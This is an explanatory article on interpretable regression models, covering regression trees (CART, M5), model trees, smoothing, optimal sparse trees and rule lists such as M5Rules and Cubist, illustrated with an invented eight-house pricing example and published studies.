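# Interpretable regression with rules and trees, compared with ensembles

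## What makes a regression model interpretable?

In statistics and machine learning, regression means predicting a number, such as the price of a house or the cost of an insurance claim. Predicting a category, such as whether a borrower will default, is called classification. A regression model uses facts about a case (its inputs) to predict the value of interest (the outcome). A program builds the model from training data, which are past cases whose outcomes are known. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, but those that run to thousands of lines usually predict better.

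Eight invented houses are enough to show the basic ideas. Prices are in thousands of euros.

| Floor area | Price, 0.5 km from a station | Price, 3 km from a station |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 300 | 200 |
| 70 m² | 380 | 240 |
| 90 m² | 460 | 280 |
| 110 m² | 540 | 320 |

The mean price is 340. A person who had to guess without knowing a house's size or location, and who wanted to keep the squared error low, would guess 340 every time. Squared error is the difference between the actual and the predicted price, multiplied by itself, so that guesses on either side of the truth count and a large miss weighs far more than a small one. For the dearest house the guess of 340 misses by 200, which gives 40,000. Over all eight houses the squared errors add up to 91,200. The measure R² compares a model with this baseline:

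R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the mean)

A perfect model scores 1 and a model no better than the mean scores 0. On new cases R² can even drop below 0.

A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in leaves. Each leaf holds one constant prediction, the average outcome of the training cases that reach it. The smallest useful tree for the eight houses has one question, whether the house is within 1 km of a station. If yes, the prediction is 420; if no, 260. The squared errors now add up to 40,000, so R² is 0.56. Each route from the top of a tree to a leaf forms a rule ("if the house is within 1 km of a station, predict 420"), so a tree has as many rules as leaves. The program picks the questions by trying many and keeping those that reduce the error most.

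Another tree might split the houses at 80 square metres and predict 280 for the smaller ones and 400 for the larger. Its R² is 0.32, lower than the first tree's, but averaging the two trees' predictions gives an R² of 0.66, higher than either tree alone. A model that averages or adds the predictions of many models is an ensemble. Random forests average hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random resample of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Even two trees are harder to interpret than one. To see why a house of 70 square metres near the station gets 350, a reader has to look up 420 in one tree and 280 in the other and average them.

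All these scores come from the same eight houses used to build the trees, so they overstate how well the trees would predict the prices of other houses. A tree with eight leaves, one for each house, would score exactly 1 but might still predict a ninth house badly. Researchers therefore set aside some cases as a test set and report the R² on those cases, called the "out-of-sample" R².

### Three senses of transparency

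Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the definition, and researchers have not agreed on one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed how machine learning papers used the term and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Some concern transparency, meaning how the model works, and Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time, which is easy with the one-question tree.

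Decomposability requires that each input, each number in the model and each step of the calculation has a meaning of its own. For example, in the linear equation that best fits the eight houses, price = 212 + 3 × area − 64 × distance, an extra square metre adds 3,000 euros and an extra kilometre from the station subtracts 64,000. These meanings can change with the choice of inputs. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system.

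Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Mathematicians can prove that the procedure for fitting a linear equation reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data, but no such proof exists for large neural networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a bank fits a tree with 500 leaves to data on house sales. Each question in the tree is easy to understand (is the house larger than 85 square metres?), so the tree is decomposable, but nobody can keep 500 rules in mind at once, so it is not simulatable as a whole. A single prediction takes only about nine questions if the tree is balanced, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 cases. Lipton noted that the size of a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path to any one leaf, and suggested that simulatability may come in two versions, one based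 on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

The opposite case is a tree with three leaves whose questions all refer to "neighbourhood score 7", a figure the bank buys from a data supplier without a description. Anyone can work out the tree's predictions by hand, but nobody can tell what the score means. Lipton's definitions make this tree simulatable but not decomposable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nest the three properties instead, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under their scheme, the tree would be neither simulatable nor decomposable. Lipton's version seems more useful in practice because the two trees need different repairs. The bank should cut back the large one and find better inputs for the small one.

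A method can also have only algorithmic transparency. Nearest neighbours predicts the price of a house by finding the most similar houses and averaging their prices. For a house of 80 square metres near the station, the two closest matches cost 380 and 460, so the prediction is 420. The procedure is clear, but with a million past sales, the model is the full list of sales, which is too long for anyone to take in. By contrast, symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. The formula may be easy to compute by hand, but the algorithm is less transparent because it tries a huge number of candidates and offers little assurance that it would find the same formula again.

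A model's type therefore does not determine whether it is interpretable. Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still sort models by type, partly out of necessity. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen methods on 216 data sets and gave each method a primary label: simulatable for trees and symbolic regression, decomposable for linear models, and algorithmically transparent for nearest neighbours. These labels describe each type at its best. The researchers note that a linear model loses transparency once it includes many squared and multiplied terms. They do not score interpretability, because no generally accepted measure exists, and they mention an earlier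 scoring scheme that, surprisingly, put decision trees near the bottom.

### Explanations after the fact

A developer can also leave a complicated model as it is and describe its behaviour afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, characterises a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. An explanation, in the usual sense of the term, is then a separate model whose job is to reproduce most of what the black box does. (By this definition even the one-question tree is a black box to a borrower if the lender keeps it secret.)

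An interpretable model is its own explanation, since a rule such as "within 1 km, predict 420" is exactly what the program computes. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method and can misdescribe the model even when the model predicts house prices correctly. One popular kind, feature attribution, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, warn that such tools feel intuitive but depend on assumptions about the data that rarely hold. Lipton is more sympathetic to post-hoc explanation because it doesn't affect the model's accuracy and because people explain their own decisions in much the same way, without access to the workings of their brains. But he also warns that a method tuned to please its audience could produce misleading explanations, as admissions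 officers have done by attributing discriminatory decisions to "leadership" or "originality".

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning (Molnar, 2025), separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which cover a whole data set. The eight houses show why neither can replace the other. Suppose a black box reproduces all eight prices exactly. Under a correct local explanation, an extra square metre would add 4,000 euros to the price of a house near the station and 2,000 euros to the price of a house 3 km away. The average of the two, 3,000 euros, is wrong for every house in the table.

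Averaging is nevertheless a common way to generalize from single cases. Jung and Bracke (2019), also on the Bank of England's staff blog, computed what drove a machine learning model's predictions of mortgage default in thousands of individual cases, then averaged the results. The model was trained on data from 6 million UK mortgages. With few exceptions, the main drivers matched those of a simple linear model, but the two models treated the interest rate very differently. When predicted risk was plotted against the interest rate, the simple model gave a straight line and the complex one gave scattered dots that went up and down.

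### Five readers

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying for whom. They distinguish six roles, from the people who create a system to those who audit it, and derive from each role what the person in it wants to know. For a regression model in a bank or an insurance company, five readers matter most. The table gives the question each would ask about a model that estimates house values.

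| Reader | Question |
|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and what would reduce the error? |
| Domain expert, such as a surveyor | Does the pattern in the model fit what is known about the housing market? |
| Validator, who checks the model independently of its developers | Are the method and its assumptions sound, and does the model suit its intended use? |
| Supervisor, a public authority that oversees the firm | Can the firm account for the model, and how will it behave in new conditions? |
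| Person affected | Why did my house get this value, and what would change it? |

To answer their questions, the person affected needs one path through the tree, while the validator needs all the paths and the training procedure. According to Jung and Bracke, the supervisor's concern with new conditions is the hardest to satisfy. For a house of 200 square metres near the station, the linear equation extrapolates to 780, while the one-question tree still gives 420. The data support neither figure, but both can be worked out in advance.

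Official definitions vary along the same lines. In the Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities. US regulators define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to a validator's concern. The OECD asks for information that affected people can easily understand.

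Interpretability can help one reader and harm another. Tomsett and colleagues mention that a lender may not want applicants to understand a credit model too well, in case they game it. The worry is realistic, since Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their credit score by regularly asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them look safer without making them more able to repay.

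Domain experts probably benefit most directly from a legible model, because they know things that the data do not contain. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, with records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than a simple linear one, and power engineers could comment on the simple model, which helped the team find faults in the data. The statistician Leo Breiman had a similar experience in the late 1970s, when he showed Colorado judges a tree that predicted how long the state's criminal cases took from arraignment to sentencing. One split singled out District N, where cases took longer, and on his way out Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

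### Breiman's verdict

Breiman helped to develop both the standard method for growing single trees and the random forest, so he had no obvious reason to favour either. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how a hundred trees arrive at a joint result. He called this conflict between prediction and interpretability the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better, and advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

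The grades for prediction came from ten classification data sets. Using a forest instead of a single tree reduced the error rate on test cases from 12.4% to 3.4% on a data set for recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet and from 5.9% to 2.9% on one about breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on one about diabetes. For regression, Breiman remarks only that the reductions in squared error are similar.

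Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from a US survey of 4,000 people. A tree with four leaves, which can be described in full in four sentences, reached an out-of-sample R² of 0.28. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees reached 0.55, but each tree has up to 64 leaves, so describing the ensemble in full would take up to 32,000 sentences.

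Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disputed the verdict from the start. He replied to Breiman that his own readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections on the same data. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin considers it normal, at least where outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. Many different models then perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She adds that the B for prediction applies to Breiman's own tree-growing program, which chooses one question at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole. The income survey only partly fits this argument. The gap between 0.28 and 0.55 is large, even though household income is surely noisy. However, a tree with four leaves is very small, and Liu and colleagues say they grew their trees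 with the same step-by-step method that Rudin criticises.

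## How is a regression tree or a model tree built and read?

Regression trees go back to 1963, when Morgan and Sonquist published AID, an algorithm for analysing survey data. Most programs today follow CART, named after the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Breiman and three colleagues. CART starts with all the training cases in one group, splits the group in two with a yes-or-no question, and then splits each new group the same way.

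### Growing a tree with CART

Predicting the mean for all eight houses gives a squared error of 91,200. The table shows how much each possible first split in CART would reduce this error.

| Question | Predictions for the two groups | Error left | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km of a station? | 420 and 260 | 40,000 | 51,200 |
| Smaller than 60 m²? | 250 and 370 | 69,600 | 21,600 |
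| Smaller than 80 m²? | 280 and 400 | 62,400 | 28,800 |
| Smaller than 100 m²? | 310 and 430 | 69,600 | 21,600 |

The distance question removes the most error, so it goes at the top of the tree. Its exact cut-off is uncertain because any value between 0.5 and 3 km separates these houses equally well. Many programs use the midpoint, here 1.75 km.

CART then considers the near houses on their own. Their squared error is 32,000. A split at 80 m² leaves 6,400 of it, while a split at 60 or 100 m² leaves 12,800, so CART chooses 80. The same question works best for the far houses, where it lowers the error from 8,000 to 1,600. The tree now has four leaves:

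| | Under 80 m² | 80 m² or more |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km of a station | 340 | 500 |
| Farther away | 220 | 300 |

The remaining error is 8,000, so R² has risen from 0.56 to 0.91. In the tree, being in the larger group adds 160 to the price near the station but only 80 farther out. The linear equation from the previous section (212 + 3 × area − 64 × distance) cannot express this difference.

CART could keep splitting until every house had its own leaf. To avoid this, it grows a large tree and then prunes it by removing branches that reduce the error too little to justify their extra leaves.

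A tree for real data takes slightly more effort to read. *Modern Rule-Based Models* (R Views, 2020) uses one to predict the prices of 932 houses in Sacramento, California. The tree has eight leaves and uses only two of the six available inputs, floor area and longitude. For each group of houses, the printed tree shows the question, the number of houses, the squared error and the mean price as a base-10 logarithm. The 71 houses below 935 square feet (87 m²) have a mean of 5.0, or about $100,000. The errors in the eight leaves add up to 18.5, compared with 48.5 for all the houses together, so R² on the training data is 0.62. The mean for the most expensive leaf, about $525,000, is based on only 42 houses.

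### Linear equations in the leaves

Prices in the eight-house example rise steadily with area, and a tree with constant leaves can only approximate this rise in steps. A model tree has a linear equation in each leaf, so two leaves are enough to reproduce all eight prices: 100 + 4 × area for the near houses and 100 + 2 × area for the far ones. *Learning with Continuous Classes* (Quinlan, 1992) introduced M5, a program that builds such trees.

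M5 begins, like CART, by growing a tree, but it measures error by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It chooses the question with the largest value of

reduction = sd(T) − Σ (|Tᵢ| / |T|) × sd(Tᵢ)

where T is the group of cases before the split, the Tᵢ are the groups after it, and |T| is the number of cases in T. The standard deviation of all eight prices is 106.8. It is 89.4 for the near houses and 44.7 for the far ones, 67.1 on average, so the distance question achieves a reduction of 39.7. The best area question achieves only 20.4.

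CART and M5 thus agree on the first question, as they typically do. Wang and Witten, in *Inducing Model Trees for Continuous Classes*, report that using one program's criterion instead of the other's makes little difference to the tree. They rebuilt M5 in 1997 as M5′ ("M5 prime") because Quinlan's short paper left out many details. M5′ stops splitting a group when it has fewer than four cases or when its standard deviation is below 5% of the whole data set's. Under these rules, the eight houses fall into the same four leaves as before.

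M5 next fits a linear equation at every node, meaning every question or leaf in the tree. Each equation may use only the inputs that appear below its node. At the root, the top node, these are distance and area, and the equation is 212 + 3 × area − 64 × distance. At the node for near houses, only area remains, and the equation is 100 + 4 × area. The leaves have nothing below them, so their equations start out as constants.

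The program then simplifies each equation by dropping terms. It needs an estimate of the error on new cases, and the average error on the training cases is too optimistic, so M5 multiplies it by

(n + v) / (n − v)

where n is the number of training cases at the node and v the number of parameters in the equation, including the constant. The root equation misses the eight prices by 20 on average. With n = 8 and v = 3 the factor is 2.2, and the estimated error is 44. Without distance, the estimate would rise to 133; without area, to 100. Both terms therefore stay.

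The factor matters most when there are few cases. With four cases, a third parameter raises the factor from 3 to 7, so M5 keeps it only if it cuts the average error by more than half. With 100 cases, a cut of about 2% is enough. Sometimes M5 drops every input, leaving only a constant. On data about 209 computer processors, Quinlan obtained a tree with four leaves, one of which predicts a performance of 217.5 for every case that reaches it.

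Finally, M5 prunes the tree from the bottom up. At each node, it compares the node's equation with the part of the tree below and keeps whichever has the lower estimated error. For the near houses, the two constant leaves have an average error of 40, which the factor of 3 raises to an estimated 120. The equation 100 + 4 × area has no error, so M5 replaces the two leaves with it. The same happens for the far houses. At the root, the single equation has an estimated error of 44 and the tree below has none, so M5 keeps the distance question and ends with a tree of one question and two equations.

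Quinlan tested M5 on artificial data with the same structure, in which one input determined which of two linear equations produced the outcome, with some noise added. M5 needed two leaves, whereas CART had needed 13 on such data. M5's relative error in cross-validation was 9.5%, compared with 17% for CART. Relative error is the variance of the errors as a share of the variance of the outcome (roughly 1 − R²). Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest and tests it on the part set aside. On a harder task, predicting the activity of 563 peptides from 128 inputs, M5's trees had fewer than ten leaves on average and a relative error of 21.4%, compared with 38.5% for a single linear equation.

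Inputs such as neighbourhood are categories with no natural order. Ten neighbourhoods can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, but Breiman and his co-authors proved that it is enough to sort them by average price and try the nine places where the sorted list can be cut. M5′ sorts once, before it grows the tree, whereas CART sorts again at every node. Wang and Witten credit this technique for reducing the relative error on data about a servo mechanism from 28.7% with M5 to 15.8% with M5′. As a result of the sorting, a question such as "is the house in Northfield, Old Town or Riverside?" may group places that have nothing in common except their prices.

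A leaf can also hold a low-degree polynomial instead of a linear equation, as in the model tree in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026). Quinlan had already considered this extension. Within such a leaf, the price per extra square metre changes with the size of the house.

### Smoothing changes what the reader sees

A model tree can jump where one leaf ends and the next begins. With the two equations above, a house of 110 m² would cost 540 at 0.9 km from the station and 320 at 1.1 km. M5 softens such jumps by blending the leaf's prediction with those of the nodes above it. Quinlan gives the formula as

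PV(S) = (nᵢ × PV(Sᵢ) + k × M(S)) / (nᵢ + k)

Here PV(Sᵢ) is the prediction passed up from the branch below, nᵢ is the number of training cases in that branch, M(S) is the prediction of the node's own equation, and k is a constant, 15 by default. The calculation starts at the leaf and repeats at each node up to the root.

For the near house of 110 m², the leaf equation gives 540 and the root equation 510. The smoothed prediction is (4 × 540 + 15 × 510) / 19 = 516.3. The root equation has most of the weight because the leaf contains only four houses. With 400 houses in the leaf, the result would be 538.9.

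Blending two linear equations yields another linear equation, so it is possible to write down what the smoothed tree computes:

| | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 100 + 4 × area | 188.4 + 3.21 × area − 50.5 × distance |
| Far | 100 + 2 × area | 188.4 + 2.79 × area − 50.5 × distance |

Smoothing shrinks the jump between 0.9 and 1.1 km from 220 to 56. But a surveyor who reads "4,000 euros per square metre" in the unsmoothed tree will be wrong about the program's predictions, which rise by 3,210. Smoothing also makes the predictions less accurate in this example, because the unsmoothed equations were exactly right.

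On real data it usually helps. Wang and Witten compared M5′ with and without smoothing on six data sets, using repeated cross-validation.

| Data set | Relative error, smoothed | Relative error, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 17.8% | 19.9% |
| Car prices | 14.9% | 18.2% |
| Processor performance | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Servo mechanism | 15.8% | 18.3% |
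| Artificial, piecewise linear | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The gain from smoothing is clearest for car prices. For house prices and processors it is smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions, and for the artificial data there is none. A modeller who wants the printed equations to match the predictions can therefore try switching smoothing off and check how much accuracy is lost. Weka, a free machine learning toolkit that includes a version of M5′, has an option to do this. Alternatively, the modeller can print the smoothed equations, which are accurate but harder to interpret because they contain a distance term that comes entirely from the root.

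Cubist, which Quinlan developed from M5, blends differently. According to tidymodels' *cubist and rulefit*, a guide to an R package, Cubist uses an updated equation that appears in the textbook *Applied Predictive Modeling*. The textbook replaces the fixed constant with a weight for the lower equation that depends on the errors of both:

weight = (Var(e_upper) − Cov(e_lower, e_upper)) / Var(e_upper − e_lower)

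Here the e's are the errors of the upper and lower equations, Var is their variance and Cov their covariance. The more accurate equation gets more weight. In the eight-house example the leaf equations make no errors, so their weight is 1 and the prediction stays at 540.

The documentation is less clear about what Cubist prints. tidymodels describes the coefficients of its equations as averages that already include the models further up the tree. Another guide, *Cubist Regresion Models*, treats the printed equations as the leaves' own and warns that a prediction uses many more equations. A validator can check which description is right by calculating a few predictions by hand and comparing them with the program's output.

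### Searching for the best tree

CART and M5 choose one question at a time and never revisit a choice. This "greedy" method can miss good trees. For example, suppose that of four other houses, a small one near the station costs 200 and a large one 400, while farther out the small one costs 400 and the large one 200. Splitting by size or by distance alone removes no error, because both groups average 300 either way. Using both questions predicts every price exactly, but a program that looks only one step ahead has no basis for choosing the first.

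Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) write in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that a bad question near the top may take many more questions to undo, which makes the tree less accurate and harder to read. There are too many possible trees to try them all. With ten yes-or-no inputs, they count about 5 million trees up to three questions deep and about 9 × 10²⁰ up to four deep.

Their own method finds the best tree for classification without trying them all. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees*, extend the idea to regression. They keep constant leaves, so that a person can print the tree on an index card and use it without adding or multiplying anything. The program looks for the tree with the lowest score, where

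score = mean squared error + λ × number of leaves

and λ is a penalty that the user sets. The table shows the best tree of each size for the eight houses.

| Leaves | Mean squared error | Score with λ = 500 | Score with λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,400 | 11,900 | 12,400 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 3,300 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,100 | 5,600 |

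With a penalty of 500, the four-leaf tree is best. With a penalty of 1,000, leaving the far houses undivided is better. CART's pruning makes a similar trade-off, but only among trees made by cutting back the one it has grown.

The search combines dynamic programming with bounds. Dynamic programming breaks a problem into smaller ones and stores their solutions. For example, the near houses under 80 m² form the same group whether the distance question or the area question comes first, so the program needs to solve that group only once. Bounds prove that a whole family of trees cannot beat the best tree found so far.

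The most effective bound uses k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into k groups so that they lie as close as possible to the mean of their group. A tree with k leaves also sorts prices into k groups, but only into groups that its questions can separate, so its error can never be lower than that of the best clustering of the prices alone. The best two clusters of the eight prices are 200 to 320 and 380 to 540, with a mean squared error of 2,760. With a penalty of 500 per leaf, no tree with two leaves can score below 3,760. Once the program has found the four-leaf tree with its score of 3,000, it can skip all two-leaf trees. It can also skip trees with six or more leaves, because their penalties alone come to at least 3,000.

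The program applies this bound to the part of a tree that it may still split. It also tightens the bound by keeping cases with identical inputs in one cluster, since no split can separate them. On aerofoil noise data, the search took less than a quarter as long with the k-means bound as with an older bound.

Zhang and colleagues often found optimal trees within seconds. One of their trees for the servo mechanism has six leaves and an R² of 0.75 on the training data. When they limited the depth to four questions, the best tree had five leaves and an R² of 0.70. They also ran the method on more than 2 million records of household electricity use. A rival program that imitates evolution had failed to finish within 30 minutes on more than 50,000 of these records. The data on hourly bike rentals in Seoul were harder, despite containing only 8,760 records. When the researchers allowed six or more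 questions in a row, 45% of the runs exceeded the five-minute limit.

In cross-validation on five data sets, the optimal trees had the lowest test errors of all the trees compared. Their advantage was clear only where they had also fitted the training data much better. The other methods often found an optimal tree too. Rudin, one of the researchers, attributes part of the gap between single trees and forests to greedy growth, but these results suggest that greedy growth often does little harm when trees are small.

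"Optimal" here also means best among trees with a limited choice of cut-offs. The method requires yes-or-no inputs, so the researchers first divided most numerical inputs into four ranges of equal width. Areas between 50 and 110 m², for example, could then be split only at 65, 80 or 95 m². A tree with a freely chosen cut-off may be better.

### Does a tree explain itself?

A small tree is easy to follow from the first question to the prediction, but it is also easy to conclude too much from it, partly because a small change in the data can produce a different tree. Suppose the far house of 90 m² had sold for 380 instead of 280, perhaps because of a new kitchen. The distance question would then reduce the squared error by 36,450 and the question about 80 m² would reduce it by 42,050, so the area question would come first. A reader who takes the first question to be the most important would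 now conclude that size matters more than location.

How much this matters depends on how deep the tree is. If it has only one question, the prediction for the far house of 110 m² jumps from 260 to 425, although the house hasn't changed. With four leaves, CART splits both halves by distance and produces the same four groups as before, and only one prediction changes, from 300 to 350. So the order of the questions is less reliable than the groups they produce, and Zhang and colleagues treat trees with the same leaves as equivalent.

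Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, is the usual way to reduce instability, but the result is no longer readable. A modeller who wants to keep a single tree can grow others on random resamples of the data and report which questions recur. An optimal search solves a different problem, which is variation between runs on the same data. Zhang and colleagues ran their program on the same data with ten random seeds and got the same tree each time, while two rival programs gave varying trees. This test doesn't show how the tree would change if the data changed.

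Inputs that rise and fall together cause another difficulty. Suppose the houses of 50, 70, 90 and 110 m² have 2, 3, 4 and 5 rooms. "At least 4 rooms" and "at least 80 m²" then describe the same split, and the program may pick either. A reader who finds only rooms in the tree might wrongly infer that area is irrelevant. In a linear leaf the choice is even wider, as all three of these equations give the correct prices for the near houses:

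- 100 + 4 × area
- 120 + 2 × area + 40 × rooms
- 80 + 6 × area − 40 × rooms

An extra room adds 40,000 euros in the second equation and subtracts 40,000 in the third. Such signs also occur in real models, such as the example in *Cubist Regresion Models*, which predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, with 14 equations, each for a different group of houses. Ten of them include the number of rooms, and eight of those give it a negative coefficient. A negative coefficient is plausible if floor area stays fixed, because more rooms then means smaller rooms, but it does not mean that houses with many rooms are cheap.

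M5 reduces the problem of near-duplicate inputs by dropping terms, but which input survives may be an accident. Removing near-duplicates beforehand, with the help of someone who knows the subject, is safer. To handle missing values, CART also looks for surrogate splits, which are questions about other inputs that divide the cases in nearly the same way. Printing them next to the main question shows the reader which others could have been used instead.

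Even without correlated inputs, a coefficient is valid only inside its leaf. In the Ames model, another 100 square feet of living area adds about 3.6% to the price of certain large houses built after 2004, but subtracts about 2.3% for houses from the same period with basements above 1,907 square feet. The second group has only 35 training houses, so the negative sign may well be due to chance. Cubist prints the number of cases beside each equation, so readers can at least see when an equation is based on few cases.

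A leaf equation can also omit an important input. The unsmoothed equation for near houses, 100 + 4 × area, does not include distance, but distance determines whether the equation applies. To find out how the prediction would change if a house were farther from the station, one has to run the house through the whole tree again with the new distance.

The path to a leaf often contains more conditions than it needs. In the Sacramento tree, the path to the smallest houses has three: below 1,594 square feet, below 1,169.5 and below 934.5. According to R Views, the last one is enough. According to tidymodels, Cubist removes such repetitions automatically when it turns paths into rules, and it can also drop conditions that contribute little to accuracy.

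Some redundant conditions are harder to spot because they concern different inputs. Suppose a lender only wants to know whether a house is worth more than 320. In the four-leaf tree, the path for a near house of 70 m² tests both distance and size, but the tree predicts 340 or 500 for every near house, so size doesn't affect the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a set of conditions that already guarantees the prediction. They also gave an efficient algorithm that removes conditions until every remaining one is necessary. They studied classification, where many leaves share the same answer. In regression the leaves usually give different numbers, so the problem arises mainly when someone converts the numbers into bands or decisions.

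The last difficulty is predicting for cases unlike any in the training data. For a near house of 200 m², the four-leaf tree predicts 500, just as it does for one of 90 m². The model tree predicts 900 without smoothing and 805 with it. A tree with constant leaves can't predict outside the range of prices in its training data, and its predictions are also less extreme than those prices. The four-leaf tree's highest prediction for the eight houses is 500, although the most expensive costs 540. A model tree avoids these limits but may continue a trend far past the point where it holds. Quinlan left open whether the ability to extrapolate was an advantage or a cause for concern.

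In *Digital Mapping of Soil Organic Carbon Based on Machine Learning*, Cubist's predictions extended above and below the range of the measurements, which a random forest can hardly do. The researchers see this as a possible strength in areas without soil samples. In house valuation, a prediction outside the range could just as easily be an error. The R version of Cubist has a setting from 0 to 100 that, according to Kuhn's manual, controls how far predictions are adjusted to fit the range of the training data. This can prevent absurd values, but it can't make up for the lack of data on large houses, so it makes sense to flag any case whose inputs lie outside the training range and have a person value it.

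## How are rule lists and rule sets read?

In a rule list, the first rule that applies makes the prediction. This list covers the eight houses, with "near" meaning within 1 km of a station:

1. If the house is near and has at least 80 m², predict 500.
2. Otherwise, if it is near, predict 340.
3. Otherwise, predict 260.

The squared errors add up to 14,400, so R² is 0.84. The best tree with three leaves makes the same predictions.

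The rules in a rule set have no order. Several may apply to the same house, and the program averages or adds their outputs. A printed rule set can look like a rule list, so a reader first has to find out how the program combines the rules.

### What "otherwise" means

To predict the price of one house from a rule list, a reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that matches. Interpreting a single rule is harder because it depends on the rules above it. Rule 2 gives an average price of 340 for near houses under 80 m², because the word "otherwise" excludes houses that rule 1 covers. A reader who saw only rule 2 would take 340 as the average for all near houses, which is actually 420.

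Reading a rule in a list without the rules before it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the list begins "if near, predict 420; otherwise, if at least 80 m², predict 300". The second rule applies only to large houses far from a station. Large houses as a whole average 400, above the overall mean of 340, but someone who read the second rule alone would think they cost less than the mean.

Later rules in a list have more unwritten conditions. Rule 5 applies only to cases that fail all four earlier rules, and a case fails a rule by missing any one of its conditions. If each earlier rule has three conditions, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to choose one missed condition from each, and any of them is enough for a case to reach rule 5.

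### Lists made from model trees

*Generating Rule Sets from Model Trees*, by Holmes, Hall and Frank, describes M5Rules, which learns a rule list from a series of model trees. M5Rules grows and prunes a tree on all the training cases, turns the best leaf into a rule and discards the rest of the tree. It then removes the cases that the rule covers and repeats the process on the others until none are left. For the eight houses, the first rule could be "if near, 100 + 4 × area". M5Rules would then fit 100 + 2 × area to the four remaining houses.

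The best leaf can simply be the one with the most cases. Holmes and colleagues also tried three criteria that take accuracy into account, but these did no better. Their example is a data set of 40 cases called "bolts", for which the program produced this list:

1. If Time ≤ 32.2 and Total > 15, predict 5.26 + 0.465 × Time.
2. Otherwise, if Time ≤ 23.2, predict 2 × Time.
3. Otherwise, predict 76 − 0.214 × Run + 0.914 × Time.

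For a case with a Time of 20 and a Total of 30, rule 1 gives 14.6. A reader who skipped rule 1 and applied rule 2 would get 40.

The first rule always matches a leaf of the original tree, but later rules may not, because they come from new trees. In the bolts example, the original tree has a leaf that predicts a constant 74.9 for 11 cases, while the list ends with an equation for 12 cases.

M5Rules with the simple criterion was significantly less accurate than the full model tree on only one of 30 data sets. It needed significantly fewer rules on ten data sets and significantly more on none. Both methods ran without smoothing, which M5Rules can't easily use because it discards the trees. Its printed equations therefore match its predictions.

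On seven of the 30 data sets, M5Rules produced an average of 1.1 rules or fewer, so its list was usually a single linear equation. On one of these, the breast tumour data, M5Rules had a mean absolute error of 8.06, compared with 8.97 for Cubist, which used 22 rules.

### When does Cubist become an ensemble?

Cubist also starts from a model tree, but it turns all the paths into rules at once. Because it then drops some of their conditions, the rules can overlap. According to tidymodels' *What's the difference between Cubist and RuleFit?*, the program finds all the rules that apply to a case and averages the results of their equations. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, but the reader has to check every rule.

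The guide's example predicts the body mass of penguins. Two of the rules are:

- If the flippers are longer than 202 mm and the penguin is female, predict −3,923.3 + 30.4 × flipper length + 136 × bill depth + 5 × bill length.
- If the flippers are longer than 202 mm and the bill is deeper than 16.4 mm, predict −7,845.8 + 58.6 × flipper length.

A female with flippers of 205 mm and a bill 17 mm deep and 45 mm long matches both rules. The first equation gives 4,846 grams and the second 4,167, so the average is 4,506. But the case counts printed beside the rules imply that all 23 training penguins that matched the second rule were male. Cubist apparently dropped the condition "male" because no female in the training data met the other two conditions. This made no difference to the training cases, but it changes the prediction for this female by 339 grams.

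Overlap is common in larger models. In the Ames house price model from the previous section, the case counts of the 14 rules add up to 2,633, although there are only 2,344 training houses.

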